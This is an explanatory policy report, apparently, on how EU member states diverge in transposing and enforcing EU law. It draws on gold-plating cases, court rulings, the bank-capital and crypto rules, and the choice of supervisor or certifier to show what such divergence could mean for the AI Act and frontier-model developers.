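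The choice therefore matters most for failures nobody has seen before. A frontier developer is more likely than most manufacturers to face one, because it sells products whose abilities nobody has had much time to study. Removing the defence would make the developer, rather than the injured patient, pay for harm the tests missed, though it would not specify which tests to run.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination alone, so an applicant whom the Danish tool had unfairly rejected could not claim compensation under it. Chambers notes that the Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025, which leaves discrimination claims to other national and EU laws. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported that the German MEP Axel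 Voss had complained that the Commission had neglected AI liability, and that other MEPs wanted to add liability provisions to the Act.

Germany published its draft transposition law in September 2025, and Chambers still described it as a draft in May 2026. A full tally won't be possible until the Commission has checked what governments notify after the deadline. Delay would create a further difference between countries, because a patient in a late country would have to rely mainly on the old rules, which lack the new directive's help with evidence. For example, the new directive presumes that a product was defective if its maker refuses a court's order to disclose documents.

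### Italy acted against ChatGPT through data-protection law

The clearest case of a member state disrupting a frontier model predates the AI Act. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which national authorities enforce. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, had not informed the people concerned and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

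The service returned on 28 April. OpenAI had added an age check and published more information about training. It had also given people across Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to the use of their data. An order from one national authority had changed how the company treated people in other countries. But most of the changes were to the service around the model. OpenAI offered to delete false information about people but told the Garante that it did not yet have the technical ability to correct it.

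The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then, OpenAI had been running ChatGPT in Italy for almost three years with the changes it made in April 2023, so the emergency order had more practical effect than the fine.

Italy could not easily repeat this against OpenAI, because the Irish authority took the lead under the GDPR once the company established its European headquarters in Ireland in February 2024. German state authorities had opened co-ordinated investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but according to Chambers, the Irish procedure effectively absorbed them before they led to any enforcement decision.

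The Chinese company DeepSeek had no such headquarters when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. The Garante asked what data it collected, and DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. German authorities, applying the same regulation, began looking into DeepSeek early that year and, according to Chambers, had reached no formal enforcement decision by May 2026.

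The Garante's DeepSeek order shows how little a country can do once anyone can download a model. The order restricted what DeepSeek could do with people's data, but DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so an Italian company could still run R1 on its own computers. The model also remained in use elsewhere.

### Which differences reach the model

A missing authority in Austria or one with only partial powers in Denmark affects people who use or complain about applications, but it does not change a frontier developer's duties for its model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It could do that whether or not all 27 governments had named a supervisor. Italy's rules for children and professionals also mostly affect applications, since a company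 can comply by changing what users in Italy see.

National differences affect models mainly through laws that weren't written for AI, such as those on data protection and copyright. Copyright may turn out to be the more important of the two. Chambers reports that a Munich court found OpenAI liable for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, because the model had memorised them. But in December 2025, in a case about an image dataset used for AI training, a Hamburg appeal court held that Germany's version of the EU exception for text and data mining covers the training of generative models. The rulings concern different facts and don't directly contradict each other, but a developer might reasonably be unsure which material it can safely use. A pending case against Google at the EU's Court of Justice could give all member states a common answer.

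None of these laws lets a national authority test a model for dangerous capabilities or order the developer to reduce them. They affect what a developer may train on and what it pays when the model causes harm. The rules on training are the most likely to have effects outside the country that makes them. A company can add an age check for Italy alone, but training a separate frontier model for Italy would be expensive. It may instead apply the strictest country's limits on training data everywhere, or stop offering the model in that country.

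## Gold-plating in financial, environmental and product directives

The AI Act is too new for anyone to count how often governments add to it. Older EU laws on pollution, banks and consumer goods have a longer record, and some national additions to them ended up in court. Most of the examples come from directives, because every country can add requirements when it transposes one.

### What governments add

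The standard forms of gold-plating are widening a directive's scope, leaving its exemptions unused, setting heavier sanctions and applying it early. Many governments also go beyond the directive's existing requirements. Thomann and Zhelyazkova (2017), in *Moving beyond (non-)compliance*, give the example of a directive that required cars to have a roadworthiness test every two years from their fourth year, but allowed governments to require earlier or more frequent tests. By 2006, only nine of 25 countries had copied the rule literally. Fourteen required an earlier first test and ten required annual tests afterwards, so at least eight did both.

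In Britain a car has its first test at three years old and another every year after that. A car that reaches the age of 12 has had ten tests, compared with five under the EU minimum, and the motorist pays for the extra ones. Thomas and Lynch-Wood (2008) point out in *Transposing European Union Law in the United Kingdom* that the annual test was older than Britain's EU membership, while the EU rule dated from 1991. Britain therefore kept its existing law rather than adding tests to the directive, and whether that counts as gold-plating depends on the definition.

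Tsipouri, a professor at the University of Athens, gives four reasons why governments go beyond directives. They may use the occasion to deal with another national concern, or they may already have a stricter law. Officials may be over-cautious because they are unsure about the details. The government may also want to protect national firms or interest groups. The British car test is an example of an older law surviving. This is probably common, since keeping a law takes less effort than changing it.

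### Extra rules are not always stricter rules

The European Commission sometimes hires legal experts to compare national laws with a directive, provision by provision. Thomann and Zhelyazkova used such reports on 31 directives, 21 on the environment and ten on migration and asylum. Their study covered 27 countries: today's EU members except Croatia, plus the UK.

For each provision in each country, the researchers recorded whether the national law had more or fewer rules than the directive, such as extra conditions, definitions or exemptions. They also recorded whether the national law was stricter or more lenient than the directive towards the people it affected.

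| | Environment | Migration and asylum |
|---|---|---|
| Observations (usually one provision in one country) | 894 | 750 |
| Most common change | Stricter than the directive (63%) | More lenient than the directive (74%) |
| Share with extra rules | 48% | 28% |
| Correlation between extra rules and strictness | −0.04 | 0.49 |

In environmental law, knowing that a government had added extra rules would not have helped predict whether it had also made the law stricter. In 44% of the environmental cases with extra rules, the national law was neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive.

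When the Belgian region of Flanders transposed a directive on public access to environmental information, it added that authorities should designate information officers. This extra rule doesn't necessarily restrict anyone's access. A directive on burning waste temporarily exempted certain plants from a limit on nitrogen oxides. Hungary made its law stricter by not transposing the exemption, so the limit applied to those plants immediately. Measuring gold-plating by the length of national laws would get both cases wrong.

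In the migration results, "lenient" means more generous to migrants, which is why they look like the opposite of gold-plating. One directive required governments to give adult refugees the same access to education as other non-EU nationals. Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Poland and Sweden gave them the same access as their own citizens. In both fields, governments mostly went further in the direction that the directives allowed. Thomann and Zhelyazkova found no conclusive evidence that countries have their own styles of gold-plating.

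For much of environmental law, Article 193 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets governments keep or adopt stricter measures than those the EU has passed under its environmental powers.

The 63% figure for environmental law covers only provisions where an expert had explicitly commented on how the national version differed, so it isn't the share of all EU environmental law that governments gold-plate. Experts may have ignored small, lawful differences, and they had trouble assessing vague provisions. Coverage was also uneven, with 95 environmental provisions for Italy and only seven each for Poland and Cyprus. Thomann and Zhelyazkova say the sample is neither complete nor representative, and use it only to compare countries and policy areas. They also studied only the written laws, so their figures don't show what the differences cost or whether the air and water got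 cleaner.

### Ireland's sewage works

Progress Ireland, a think tank that campaigns for more building, points out that Ireland requires developers to assess the environmental impact of any new waste-water plant that serves more than 10,000 people. EU law requires this only for plants that serve more than 150,000, and for smaller ones the authorities need only check whether an assessment is necessary.

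These figures match the law, except that the legal unit is "population equivalent", the amount of pollution one person produces in a day, so factory waste counts too. The EU threshold is in Annex I of the environmental impact assessment directive, and the Irish one is in the 2001 planning regulations.

The Irish threshold is less clearly gold-plating in the strict sense. For smaller plants, the directive requires governments to decide case by case or set their own thresholds, and Ireland set one. It may have had reason to be careful, because in 1999 it lost a case at the EU's Court of Justice over thresholds that exempted damaging projects, including peat extraction, from assessment.

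Whoever builds the plant, usually the state water company, bears the cost first, and its customers or taxpayers eventually pay. Progress Ireland puts the average time for an impact assessment across the EU at 30 months. But a plant for 50,000 people might have needed an assessment even without the Irish rule, if the initial check had raised concerns, so the rule adds delay only for plants that would have passed that check. Assessments of those plants are the least likely to find anything serious, so the environmental benefit is probably small, though Progress Ireland gives no figures for it.

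The threshold has not led to a court case, and the government could raise it without any change in EU law. Progress Ireland doesn't think that would solve much, because it sees the directives themselves as the bigger obstacle to building, even in a country that adds nothing to them.

### Options in the bank capital rules

Bank capital rules are a closer parallel to the AI Act, because most of them have been in a regulation since 2014. That regulation and its companion directive left many choices to governments and supervisors. The European Central Bank (ECB), which took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, found more than 100 that were left to supervisors.

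One of the choices concerns the limit on large loans. A bank may normally lend no more than 25% of its core capital to a single client or group of connected clients, but for a transitional period governments could exempt loans to other companies in the bank's own group. A banking group could therefore lend far more between its subsidiaries in one country than in another under the same regulation.

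A government that refuses the exemption is gold-plating in the broader sense of the term, but it also protects depositors if a sister company fails. Granting the exemption loosens the rules for the bank and shifts some of the risk to its creditors and, in a crisis, perhaps to taxpayers. Banks that worked in several countries also had to spend money keeping track of the different limits in each.

In March 2016 the ECB adopted a regulation and a guide that set a common policy for the choices left to supervisors, and the regulation took effect that October. They removed many differences among the largest euro-area banks. The ECB could not change the choices that the law had given to governments, so differences created by national parliaments or ministries remained. For loans within a group, for example, the ECB's policy applied only where the government had not used its own option.

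*The Simplification of EU Financial Regulation* (Wright, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2025) also lists national fragmentation as only one of six sources of complexity in financial rules. Most of the others arise when EU institutions write the rules, for example when they pass ambiguous laws and then add layers of technical standards and guidance. The texts for a single directive on financial markets, MiFID II, are longer than most versions of the Bible. The paper says that many factors besides regulation contribute to Europe's small capital markets, and that markets in Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark are well developed under the same EU framework. Wright and his co-authors might have been expected to blame regulation, since they work for New Financial, a think tank with funding from the capital markets industry.

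### Germany's extra tests for building products

Manufacturers put the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets the EU's requirements, and they can then sell it in any member state. Germany demanded more for some building products that already had the mark. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Urteil des Gerichtshofs (Zehnte Kammer)* (2014), the judgment in *Commission v Germany*, it had extra requirements for three groups of products:

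- Makers of rubber-like seals for pipes had to have a recognised laboratory test them.
- Mineral-wool insulation needed a German approval covering how it smoulders.
- Gates, windows and outside doors needed a German conformity mark, the Ü mark, because of how they behave in a fire.

Germany argued that the European standards had gaps and that an incomplete standard should count as no standard. For example, there was no shared method for testing how insulation smoulders, and Germany wanted to keep its own tests until there was one.

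Foreign manufacturers bore much of the cost. The European Commission's *Free movement of goods* (2012), which announced that the Commission was taking Germany to court, said that manufacturers from other member states had great difficulty selling construction products there. TTJ, a timber trade magazine, reported similar complaints from parquet importers, who called the Ü mark a barrier to entry. The Commission and the importers both had an interest in the case, and neither put a figure on the losses.

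The Court ruled against Germany in October 2014. If a government thinks a European standard is incomplete, it can ask for a review of the standard or use the directive's safeguard procedure against a particular product. The judges held that a government must use these procedures even if it is right about the gap. Otherwise any country could block a product simply because it considered it unsafe. The Commission had also accused Germany of breaking the rules systematically, but it had given only the three examples, so the Court limited its ruling to them.

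The judges did not have to decide whether the German tests made buildings safer, and the case produced no evidence on fires or leaks. Germany continued to believe that the tests improved safety. According to the German Federal Ministry for the Environment's *Construction products* (2017), the government sued the Commission that year over the standards for wood flooring and sports surfaces. It said that builders fitting a nursery floor would no longer be able to check whether it gave off harmful substances. Germany lost that case in 2019 and its appeal in 2020.

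Dropping the Ü mark did not end the extra demands immediately. *Ü-mark replacement in sight*, an article in the concrete industry magazine BFT International, explains that German building law still required proof on points the European standards did not cover, but manufacturers could no longer use the mark to provide it. Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency, says that additional technical documentation may fill such gaps until the European standards are complete. To a manufacturer, this might feel much like the old system.

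### Germany's toy limits and the treaty's exception

When the EU has harmonised a subject under Article 114, the treaty article on which the AI Act is based, governments can lawfully keep or adopt stricter rules if they meet the conditions in paragraphs 4 to 6 of that article. Those conditions are much easier to meet for an existing rule than for a new one.

Under paragraph 4, a government can keep an existing national rule for a major reason, such as public health, public security or the protection of the environment or the workplace. Under paragraph 5, a government that wants a new rule needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace, and general public health grounds are not enough. It must also show that the problem is specific to its country and arose after the EU adopted its law.

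In both cases the government must notify the Commission and give its reasons. Under paragraph 6, the Commission has six months to decide whether the rule discriminates arbitrarily, is a disguised restriction on trade or obstructs the single market. It can take up to six more months if the case is complex and poses no danger to human health. If it doesn't answer in time, the government may go ahead.

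Germany used the exception for old rules to defend its limits on heavy metals in toys. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Court, in line with the General Court, confirms the Commission's ban* (2015), the EU adopted a new toy directive with new limits in 2009. Germany asked to keep its existing limits for lead, barium, antimony, arsenic and mercury, which matched the EU's previous standard. In March 2012 the Commission refused for antimony, arsenic and mercury, and allowed the limits for lead and barium only until 21 July 2013 at the latest.

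Germany sued, and in May 2013 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) announced that it could keep all its limits until the General Court had ruled. When that judgment came in 2014, the results differed by metal:

- **Antimony, arsenic and mercury:** Germany lost because it had not proved that its limits protected children better.
- **Lead:** Germany won because the Commission had contradicted itself.
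- **Barium:** The judges did not need to decide because the Commission had meanwhile changed the EU limit.

The contradiction over lead concerned the time limit on the Commission's approval. Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, explains that the Commission had found Germany's lead limit justified but approved it only until almost the day the old national standards were due to lapse anyway. The approval therefore had very little effect. Germany appealed over the other three metals and lost again in July 2015.

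It was hard to tell which limits were stricter because they applied to different quantities. The old German limits capped how much of a metal a child's body could absorb in a day, while the new ones capped how much a toy could release per kilogram of each kind of material. Once converted, the German limits were stricter for some materials and looser for others, so they may have protected children more from some toys and less from others. Toy makers selling across Europe presumably had to check their products against both sets of limits while the dispute lasted.

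The judges did allow a government to assess a health risk differently from EU lawmakers without new scientific evidence, as long as it can show that its existing rule protects people better. Germany had not shown that its rule did so.

### France's more generous liability law

France went further than the EU's 1985 product liability directive, and in this case consumers clearly gained. In *Commission of the European Communities v French Republic* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on three additions in a French law of 1998.

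The directive covered property damage only above €500, while the French law had no minimum. If a faulty kettle ruined a €300 carpet, a French owner could therefore use the new law, but other Europeans had to rely on ordinary contract or negligence rules. The French owner could also sue the shop as if it had made the kettle, whereas the directive made a supplier liable only if nobody could identify the producer and the supplier failed to name its own source within a reasonable time.

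The third addition restricted two of the producer's defences, including the development-risk defence for undiscoverable defects. When a defect appeared within ten years of the product's release, a French producer could use them only if it had taken appropriate steps to prevent harm.

France argued that consumer protection had become more important since 1985 and that the directive should be read as a minimum. It also said that the €500 threshold unfairly denied people access to the courts. The judges rejected these arguments. The EU had adopted the directive under an older treaty article that, unlike today's Article 114, had no exception for stricter national rules, and the directive fully harmonised the matters it covered. They added that the threshold was meant to avoid an excessive number of disputes. Making shops liable would also multiply court cases, because a shop that lost would try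 to recover the money from the producer.

The directive let governments abolish the development-risk defence, but the Court held that this did not allow them to attach new conditions to it. The revised directive of 2024 gives governments a similar choice. A government that offered frontier developers the defence only if they had monitored their models after release would probably face the same objection, even though abolishing the defence would be much harsher.

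France was slow to comply. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 14 March 2006* (2006) records that parliament changed the law only in December 2004, after the Commission had returned to court and requested a penalty of €137,150 a day. The new law fixed two of the three problems and part of the third, but a supplier could still be liable after naming its own source. The Commission reduced its request to €13,715 a day for the remaining problem, but the judges set the penalty at €31,650, according to Agence Europe's *France must conform with first Court ruling on "strict product liability" regulation* (2006). The French parliament corrected the clause the following month.

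French shops and producers had borne the cost of the extra rules, which benefited people with small claims. So by insisting on a uniform rule, the EU reduced consumer protection, at least on paper.

### What gold-plating costs

Most of the evidence on cost comes from Britain, where gold-plating was a political issue for years. Eight of the 14 cases in Tsipouri's list are British. That may reflect closer scrutiny rather than more gold-plating, since the case studies that Thomann and Zhelyazkova cite describe the UK as transposing directives fairly literally.

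A 2004 report for the British Chambers of Commerce compared 100 directives with the British laws that transposed them and found that the British versions were on average 334% as long. But Thomas and Lynch-Wood point out that a longer law may simply be clearer, or include separate provisions for Scotland and Wales. Word counts also depend on the language. The British rules on emissions trading had more than twice as many words as the directive, while the German rules had fewer, perhaps partly because German joins nouns together.

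A later report for the Federation of Small Businesses and the Foreign Policy Centre, a think tank, took the more sensible approach of examining the laws themselves. It covered eight directives and found that Britain had widened the scope and imposed real costs in some cases. In several others, the problem was unclear drafting rather than an added burden.

The government responded to the complaints by appointing Neil Davidson, a lawyer, to investigate. The *Davidson review* (2006) concluded that over-implementation might be less widespread than critics claimed, although there were still burdens to remove. According to Thomas and Lynch-Wood, Davidson found specific problems in ten areas, including financial services, food hygiene and waste. He also found that many complaints about gold-plating were really about the EU law itself, and that exceeding the minimum sometimes brought benefits as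 well as costs.

Seven years later the UK Government's *Gold-Plating Review* (2013) examined 88 proposals to implement EU measures between July 2011 and December 2012. In 85% of them, the government placed no burdens on business beyond the EU's requirements. In 12 cases departments kept older, stricter British rules. Only one department proposed a new burden, a plan to charge the full cost of certain public services, and ministers refused it. Departments also applied four measures early, a standard form of gold-plating, but each time to reduce burdens on business sooner.

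These reviews are better evidence than the word counts, but neither was independent. Davidson became the government's chief adviser on Scottish law in the year he reported. By 2013 the government had promised to end gold-plating, so in that year's review it was in effect assessing its own performance. Its official guidance counted keeping stricter British rules as gold-plating, and on that definition it could have reported 12 cases out of 88 rather than "very little evidence". The 2013 review covered only new measures, not the laws already in force. Davidson did not look at whether Britain had done too little in some areas, or whether its inspectors enforced EU rules more strictly than inspectors elsewhere.

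A dispute over energy certificates shows how hard it can be to judge whether an addition to a directive is worth its cost. An EU directive required home sellers to provide an energy certificate no more than ten years old. In 2007 the British government decided to require a new one at every sale, which a minister defended as "green-plating". Buyers would get more recent information, but a home sold three times in ten years would need three certificates instead of one. Critics objected that the government's analysis did not justify the cost. After surveyors took the government to court, it temporarily accepted certificates up to a year old while it consulted again.

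Fear of gold-plating can also lead governments to regulate too little. Thomas and Lynch-Wood report that the British environment department did only the minimum to transpose a directive on liability for environmental damage, even though its own analysis suggested that going further could benefit the public overall. A parliamentary committee blamed the department's fear of being accused of gold-plating.

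There is less evidence from elsewhere in the EU. The OECD, which warned that gold-plating often goes unchecked, also found in 2025 that only a handful of governments actively use one another's impact assessments, or the Commission's, when they transpose a directive. Most governments therefore can't say how much they add or whether the additions are worthwhile. Eckhardt, in *Gold-Plating of EU Law*, notes that Germany's federal and state governments agreed in December 2025 to implement EU law without extra burdens, but that gold-plating is still common there despite repeated commitments. He wants to limit it to justified cases rather than ban it.

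### What carries over to the AI Act

The 63% figure for environmental law does not carry over to the AI Act, because much of environmental law expressly allows governments to go further and the Act mostly does not. Governments also don't have to transpose the Act, because it is a regulation, so they have fewer chances to widen its scope or drop an exemption. Thomas and Lynch-Wood note that the Commission has recommended regulations over directives partly for this reason. But governments can still make some additions to a regulation. Tsipouri's list includes Danish rules connected with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. The bank capital rules also show how many choices lawmakers can put into a regulation when they can't agree.

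The ruling on German building products applies most directly to AI systems. High-risk systems will also carry the CE mark, and companies will be able to use European standards to show compliance. Those standards were late, and some will probably have gaps. If Denmark thought the standard for hiring tools required too little testing for discrimination, it could not simply require a Danish test as well. It would have to object to the standard or act against a particular tool through the Act's own procedures.

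The treaty's exception would give governments little help with frontier models. Few governments had rules for such models before the Act, so they have few to keep. To introduce a new rule, a government would need new evidence about the environment or the workplace and a problem specific to its country. A model that helps people make biological weapons is a danger everywhere, so it would be a poor basis for an exception in a single country such as Denmark. A government worried about how AI affects its workers might have a slightly better chance, but it could probably use the Act's own clause on worker protection instead.

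Differences in enforcement carry over most easily to AI, and the older studies measured them least. Davidson used the term "regulatory creep" for unclear guidance and over-zealous enforcement, which can add to a company's burden without any change in the law. Applying the same article, one authority might accept a short description of how people oversee the Danish hiring tool, while another might demand months of records.

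National additions that breached the AI Act could also outlast several generations of models, unless the government withdrew them or a company persuaded a national court to set them aside. Nine years passed between the Commission's first letter about German building products and the judgment, and France took eight years to remove the last of its three additions. By comparison, ChatGPT was less than four years old when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over models in August 2026.

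## When companies can choose their supervisor

A company can profit from uneven enforcement only if it can change the authority it answers to. Moving from country A to country B then pays if:

(compliance cost in A − compliance cost in B) + (expected penalty in A − expected penalty in B) > cost of moving

The expected penalty is the chance of a fine multiplied by its size, and all the amounts must cover the same period.

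Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Danish firm with the hiring tool spends €400,000 a year satisfying the authority in country A. The authority in country B accepts less paperwork, which would cost the firm €250,000 a year. The firm's annual risk of a fine is 10% in A, where the fine would be €3 million, and 2% in B, where it would be €1 million. Its expected penalties are therefore €300,000 a year in A and €20,000 in B. Moving to B would save €150,000 on compliance and €280,000 on expected penalties, or €430,000 a year. If the move costs €1 million, the firm would recover that amount during the third year.

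Most of that saving comes from weaker enforcement. Even if both authorities demanded identical paperwork, the move would pay for itself within four years. A law with the same text in every country, such as the AI Act, therefore doesn't remove the incentive to move. But a firm might lose customers, such as hospitals or banks, if it had just moved to the country with the weakest supervisor.

### Moving saves a frontier developer nothing on its model

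The example assumes that a firm's address determines who supervises it. But the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models wherever the developer is based. If a frontier developer moved from Paris to Dublin, both brackets in the formula would be zero, and the developer would lose the cost of the move.

The Danish firm has a little more to gain, though less than the example suggests. Under EU product law, each market surveillance authority can act against products sold in its own country, wherever the maker is based. If the firm moved to Malta, the Danish authority could still investigate the tool sold in Denmark. The firm might keep some of the saving, because an authority can inspect a nearby office more easily than one abroad and may be tempted to leave a foreign firm to its home supervisor.

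The home country matters more for banks and insurers, because the Act generally has their financial supervisor check their high-risk AI as well. A lender that chose its home country for a lenient banking supervisor would therefore seem to get the same supervisor for its credit-scoring software.

Companies can also change supervisor without moving, because a product's supervisor depends partly on who made it. A frontier developer that preferred a national authority to the AI Office could let an independent firm build a hiring tool on its model and sell it. The developer would have to give up control of the product and much of the profit, which seems a lot to give up for more lenient supervision.

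### Banks do more business where rules are lighter

The best statistics on regulatory arbitrage come from banking. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) compares annual growth in banks' claims on each country with three worldwide surveys of banking rules. The data cover lending and investment by banks from 26 countries in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007.

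Claims grew faster where the rules were lighter. Other things being equal, growth was 2.25 percentage points a year higher in the country that restricted banks' activities least than in the one that restricted them most. This is a large difference, since average growth was 2.89%. In a country where foreign banks had $10 billion of claims, it would amount to about $225 million in a year. Countries with an independent banking supervisor also attracted less new money. In a separate dataset of 301 large banks, those from strict countries were more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in countries with lighter rules.

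Governments might also change their rules in response to the money coming in, or an economic boom might affect both the rules and the inflows. Houston and colleagues controlled for growth opportunities and for lasting differences between countries, and their main results held, but they acknowledge that such problems are hard to eliminate. Their data assign each bank to the country of its headquarters, so they show where banks did business but not whether any bank moved its headquarters to get a new supervisor.

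Strict rules at home may also encourage banks to take more risks abroad. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, examined 155 banks and 9,613 firms in 16 central and eastern European countries, where foreign banks own much of the industry. Banks had lower lending standards abroad when their home country placed tighter restrictions on side activities such as insurance and property investment. Lower barriers to new competitors at home were also associated with lower standards abroad, as were higher capital requirements, though less strongly.

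The researchers compared towns within the same country. In the Czech Republic, for example, a Belgian bank's subsidiary may dominate one town and an Austrian bank's subsidiary another. Czech rules apply in both towns, so they can't explain why one bank lends more freely than the other, but differences between Belgian and Austrian rules might.

Ongena, Popov and Udell measured lending standards by looking at firms without audited accounts, which are riskier for a lender. In the draft they circulated in 2011, such a firm was 6.9% less likely to be refused a loan if the local banks faced tight activity limits at home (the 75th percentile) than if they faced loose ones (the 25th). Firms with audited accounts had about the same chance of refusal either way. The researchers couldn't see which bank had received each application, so they matched firms to the banks with branches nearby.

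A strict rule can push a risk elsewhere instead of removing it. For example, a frontier developer might follow the rules carefully in the EU while trying out its riskier products in other markets first.

Takeovers show a related pattern. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 cross-border deals and found that buyers tended to come from more strongly regulated countries than the banks they bought. The buyers may have wanted to escape their own regulators, but a well-supervised buyer might also improve a badly run bank. Karolyi concluded in an article for the London School of Economics that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may be no cause for concern.

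### Cyprus supervised investment firms for the whole EU

Investment firms can choose their supervisor, which AI developers mostly cannot do. A firm licensed in one EU country can use that licence as a "passport" to sell in all the others, and its home authority supervises those sales.

*Peer review on supervision of cross-border activities of investment firms* (2022) shows how badly this can work. In it, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which co-ordinates national supervisors, reviewed six of them. In 2020 the Cypriot authority was responsible for 239 firms and had 13 full-time staff for ongoing supervision, five of whom handled investigations and enforcement. On average, a supervisor had to monitor 30 of the riskier firms.

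Many Cypriot firms used aggressive marketing to sell speculative products to the public in other countries. A common product was the contract for difference, which is essentially a bet on whether a price will rise or fall. Cyprus reported by far the most complaints about cross-border business of the six countries. ESMA described the Cypriot authority's interventions as "too little and/or too late". Even firms with serious or repeated breaches often received only a suspension of a few weeks or another settlement. After the review, ESMA issued formal recommendations only to the Cypriot authority.

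The expected penalty in Cyprus was evidently low, but firms may have gone there for other reasons, since Cyprus also had low corporate tax and many lawyers and accountants who work in English. ESMA was assessing the supervisors and did not examine why companies chose them.

Cyprus also had little incentive to be strict, because it gained jobs and fees from the firms while most of the customers who lost money lived elsewhere. Distance made the problem worse, because complaints from foreign customers can take longer to reach the home authority and its staff may not be able to read the advertisements. The other five authorities had weaknesses too, and most didn't know enough about whether, or how much, their firms operated abroad.

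Cyprus remained popular with firms after the review. According to FX News Group, 78 of the 386 firms that served ordinary investors across borders in 2023 were based there, more than in any other country but 11 fewer than the year before. In July 2026, ESMA (2026) reported that all six authorities had improved their supervision, with better checks on firms' plans to sell abroad and more targeted action against firms. ESMA was partly judging its own review, but public criticism does seem to have changed how the authorities worked.

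### Malta's crypto licences and the French response

The EU's crypto regulation, known as MiCA, is a closer parallel to the AI Act because it's a new regulation with the same text in every country. Unlike the AI Act, it lets companies use a licence from any member state to operate across the EU.

Malta had regulated crypto companies since 2018 and was quick to grant licences under the new rules. In July 2025 ESMA reviewed how it had done so. According to BusinessNow.mt, the Maltese authority fully met expectations for its resources and largely met them for supervision, but only partially met them for licensing. The criticism concerned one unnamed company, which had received its licence while important issues were unresolved. Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* reported that the reviewers couldn't understand why Malta hadn't made the company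 fix them first. Malta gave up its best chance to insist on changes, because an authority has the most influence over a company before it grants a licence.

The Maltese authority, the MFSA, welcomed the review and said it hoped the findings would give "further confidence to those considering licensing in Malta" (MFSA, 2025), which seems intended partly to attract firms. It also defended its enforcement record, citing 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties in a year. That averages about €6,900 per action, a very small sum for a large crypto exchange, although some of the actions probably involved no fine.

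France's market regulator, the AMF, wanted stronger measures. In Reuters' *Exclusive-France threatens to block crypto licence 'passporting' in EU regulatory fight* (2025), the AMF's president accused crypto companies of "regulatory shopping" for the country with the fewest requirements. She said France might refuse to recognise other countries' licences, and compared this to using an atomic weapon. France, Italy and Austria also asked EU lawmakers to put ESMA in charge of the major crypto companies. The AMF repeated its threat in 2026, according to PYMNTS.

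The president of France's AMF named no company that had shopped for a licence, and the three regulators gave no examples of countries interpreting the rules differently. France also has an interest in giving ESMA more power, since ESMA is based in Paris. Reuters notes that two big American exchanges got their licences in small countries, Coinbase in Luxembourg and Gemini in Malta, but they may have had other reasons for choosing them. So there is good evidence that Malta granted one licence too early, but much weaker evidence that companies went there because licences were easier to get.

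The French threat might still discourage companies from shopping for a supervisor. A company that saved money by choosing a lenient country would have to weigh the savings against the risk of losing its French customers, who are worth far more to most crypto companies than a few months of easier paperwork.

### Choosing a certifier or a sandbox

Under the AI Act, companies that need an outside check before sale can generally choose any notified body designated for that type of product, and its certificate is valid throughout the EU. Notified bodies charge the companies whose products they check, so a strict one may lose customers.

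In 2012, reporters from the medical journal *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested this system by posing as the manufacturer of a metal-on-metal hip implant that did not exist. They approached notified bodies with documents describing a design similar to an implant that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010. Some notified bodies were prepared to certify the fake hip despite its dangerous flaws. The reporters were looking for weak certifiers, so their investigation can't show how common those were, but a manufacturer with a bad product would look for them too.

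When any one body's certificate opens the whole market, the system depends heavily on its weakest certifiers. With enough certifiers, even a small failure rate can matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 bodies each have a 5% chance of passing a dangerous product, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because an obviously dangerous product would probably fail everywhere.

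The EU replaced its medical-device directives with a stricter regulation in 2017. Every notified body had to apply for designation again, and experts from other countries and the Commission joined the national authority in assessing each one. The AI Act also has some protection against shopping. A company applying for certification under the Act's own procedure must declare that it hasn't sent the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they refuse. These rules make it harder to try again after a refusal, but they don't stop a company from asking around before it applies, as the reporters did.

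Companies may also have some choice of regulatory sandbox. Those that follow a sandbox's guidance in good faith are protected from fines under the Act for what they do in the sandbox, and authorities in other countries must take its final report into account. A company might therefore look for the most generous sandbox, but it might equally prefer one whose staff understand its product.

Neither choice lets a developer avoid its duties for a frontier model. The model needs no certificate from a notified body, and the Commission would still supervise it even if a product built on it had been through a lenient sandbox. The danger is in products built on the model, such as the German manufacturer's diagnostic software.

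### Delaying or skipping the EU

A frontier developer can avoid the EU's rules for a model by keeping it off the EU market. Several companies have delayed AI products there or withheld them:

| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Ireland's data-protection authority wanted more information |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
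| Apple's AI features for iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | EU competition rules for large digital platforms |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can process images | September 2024 | No licence for EU companies | Unpredictable regulation, especially on data protection |

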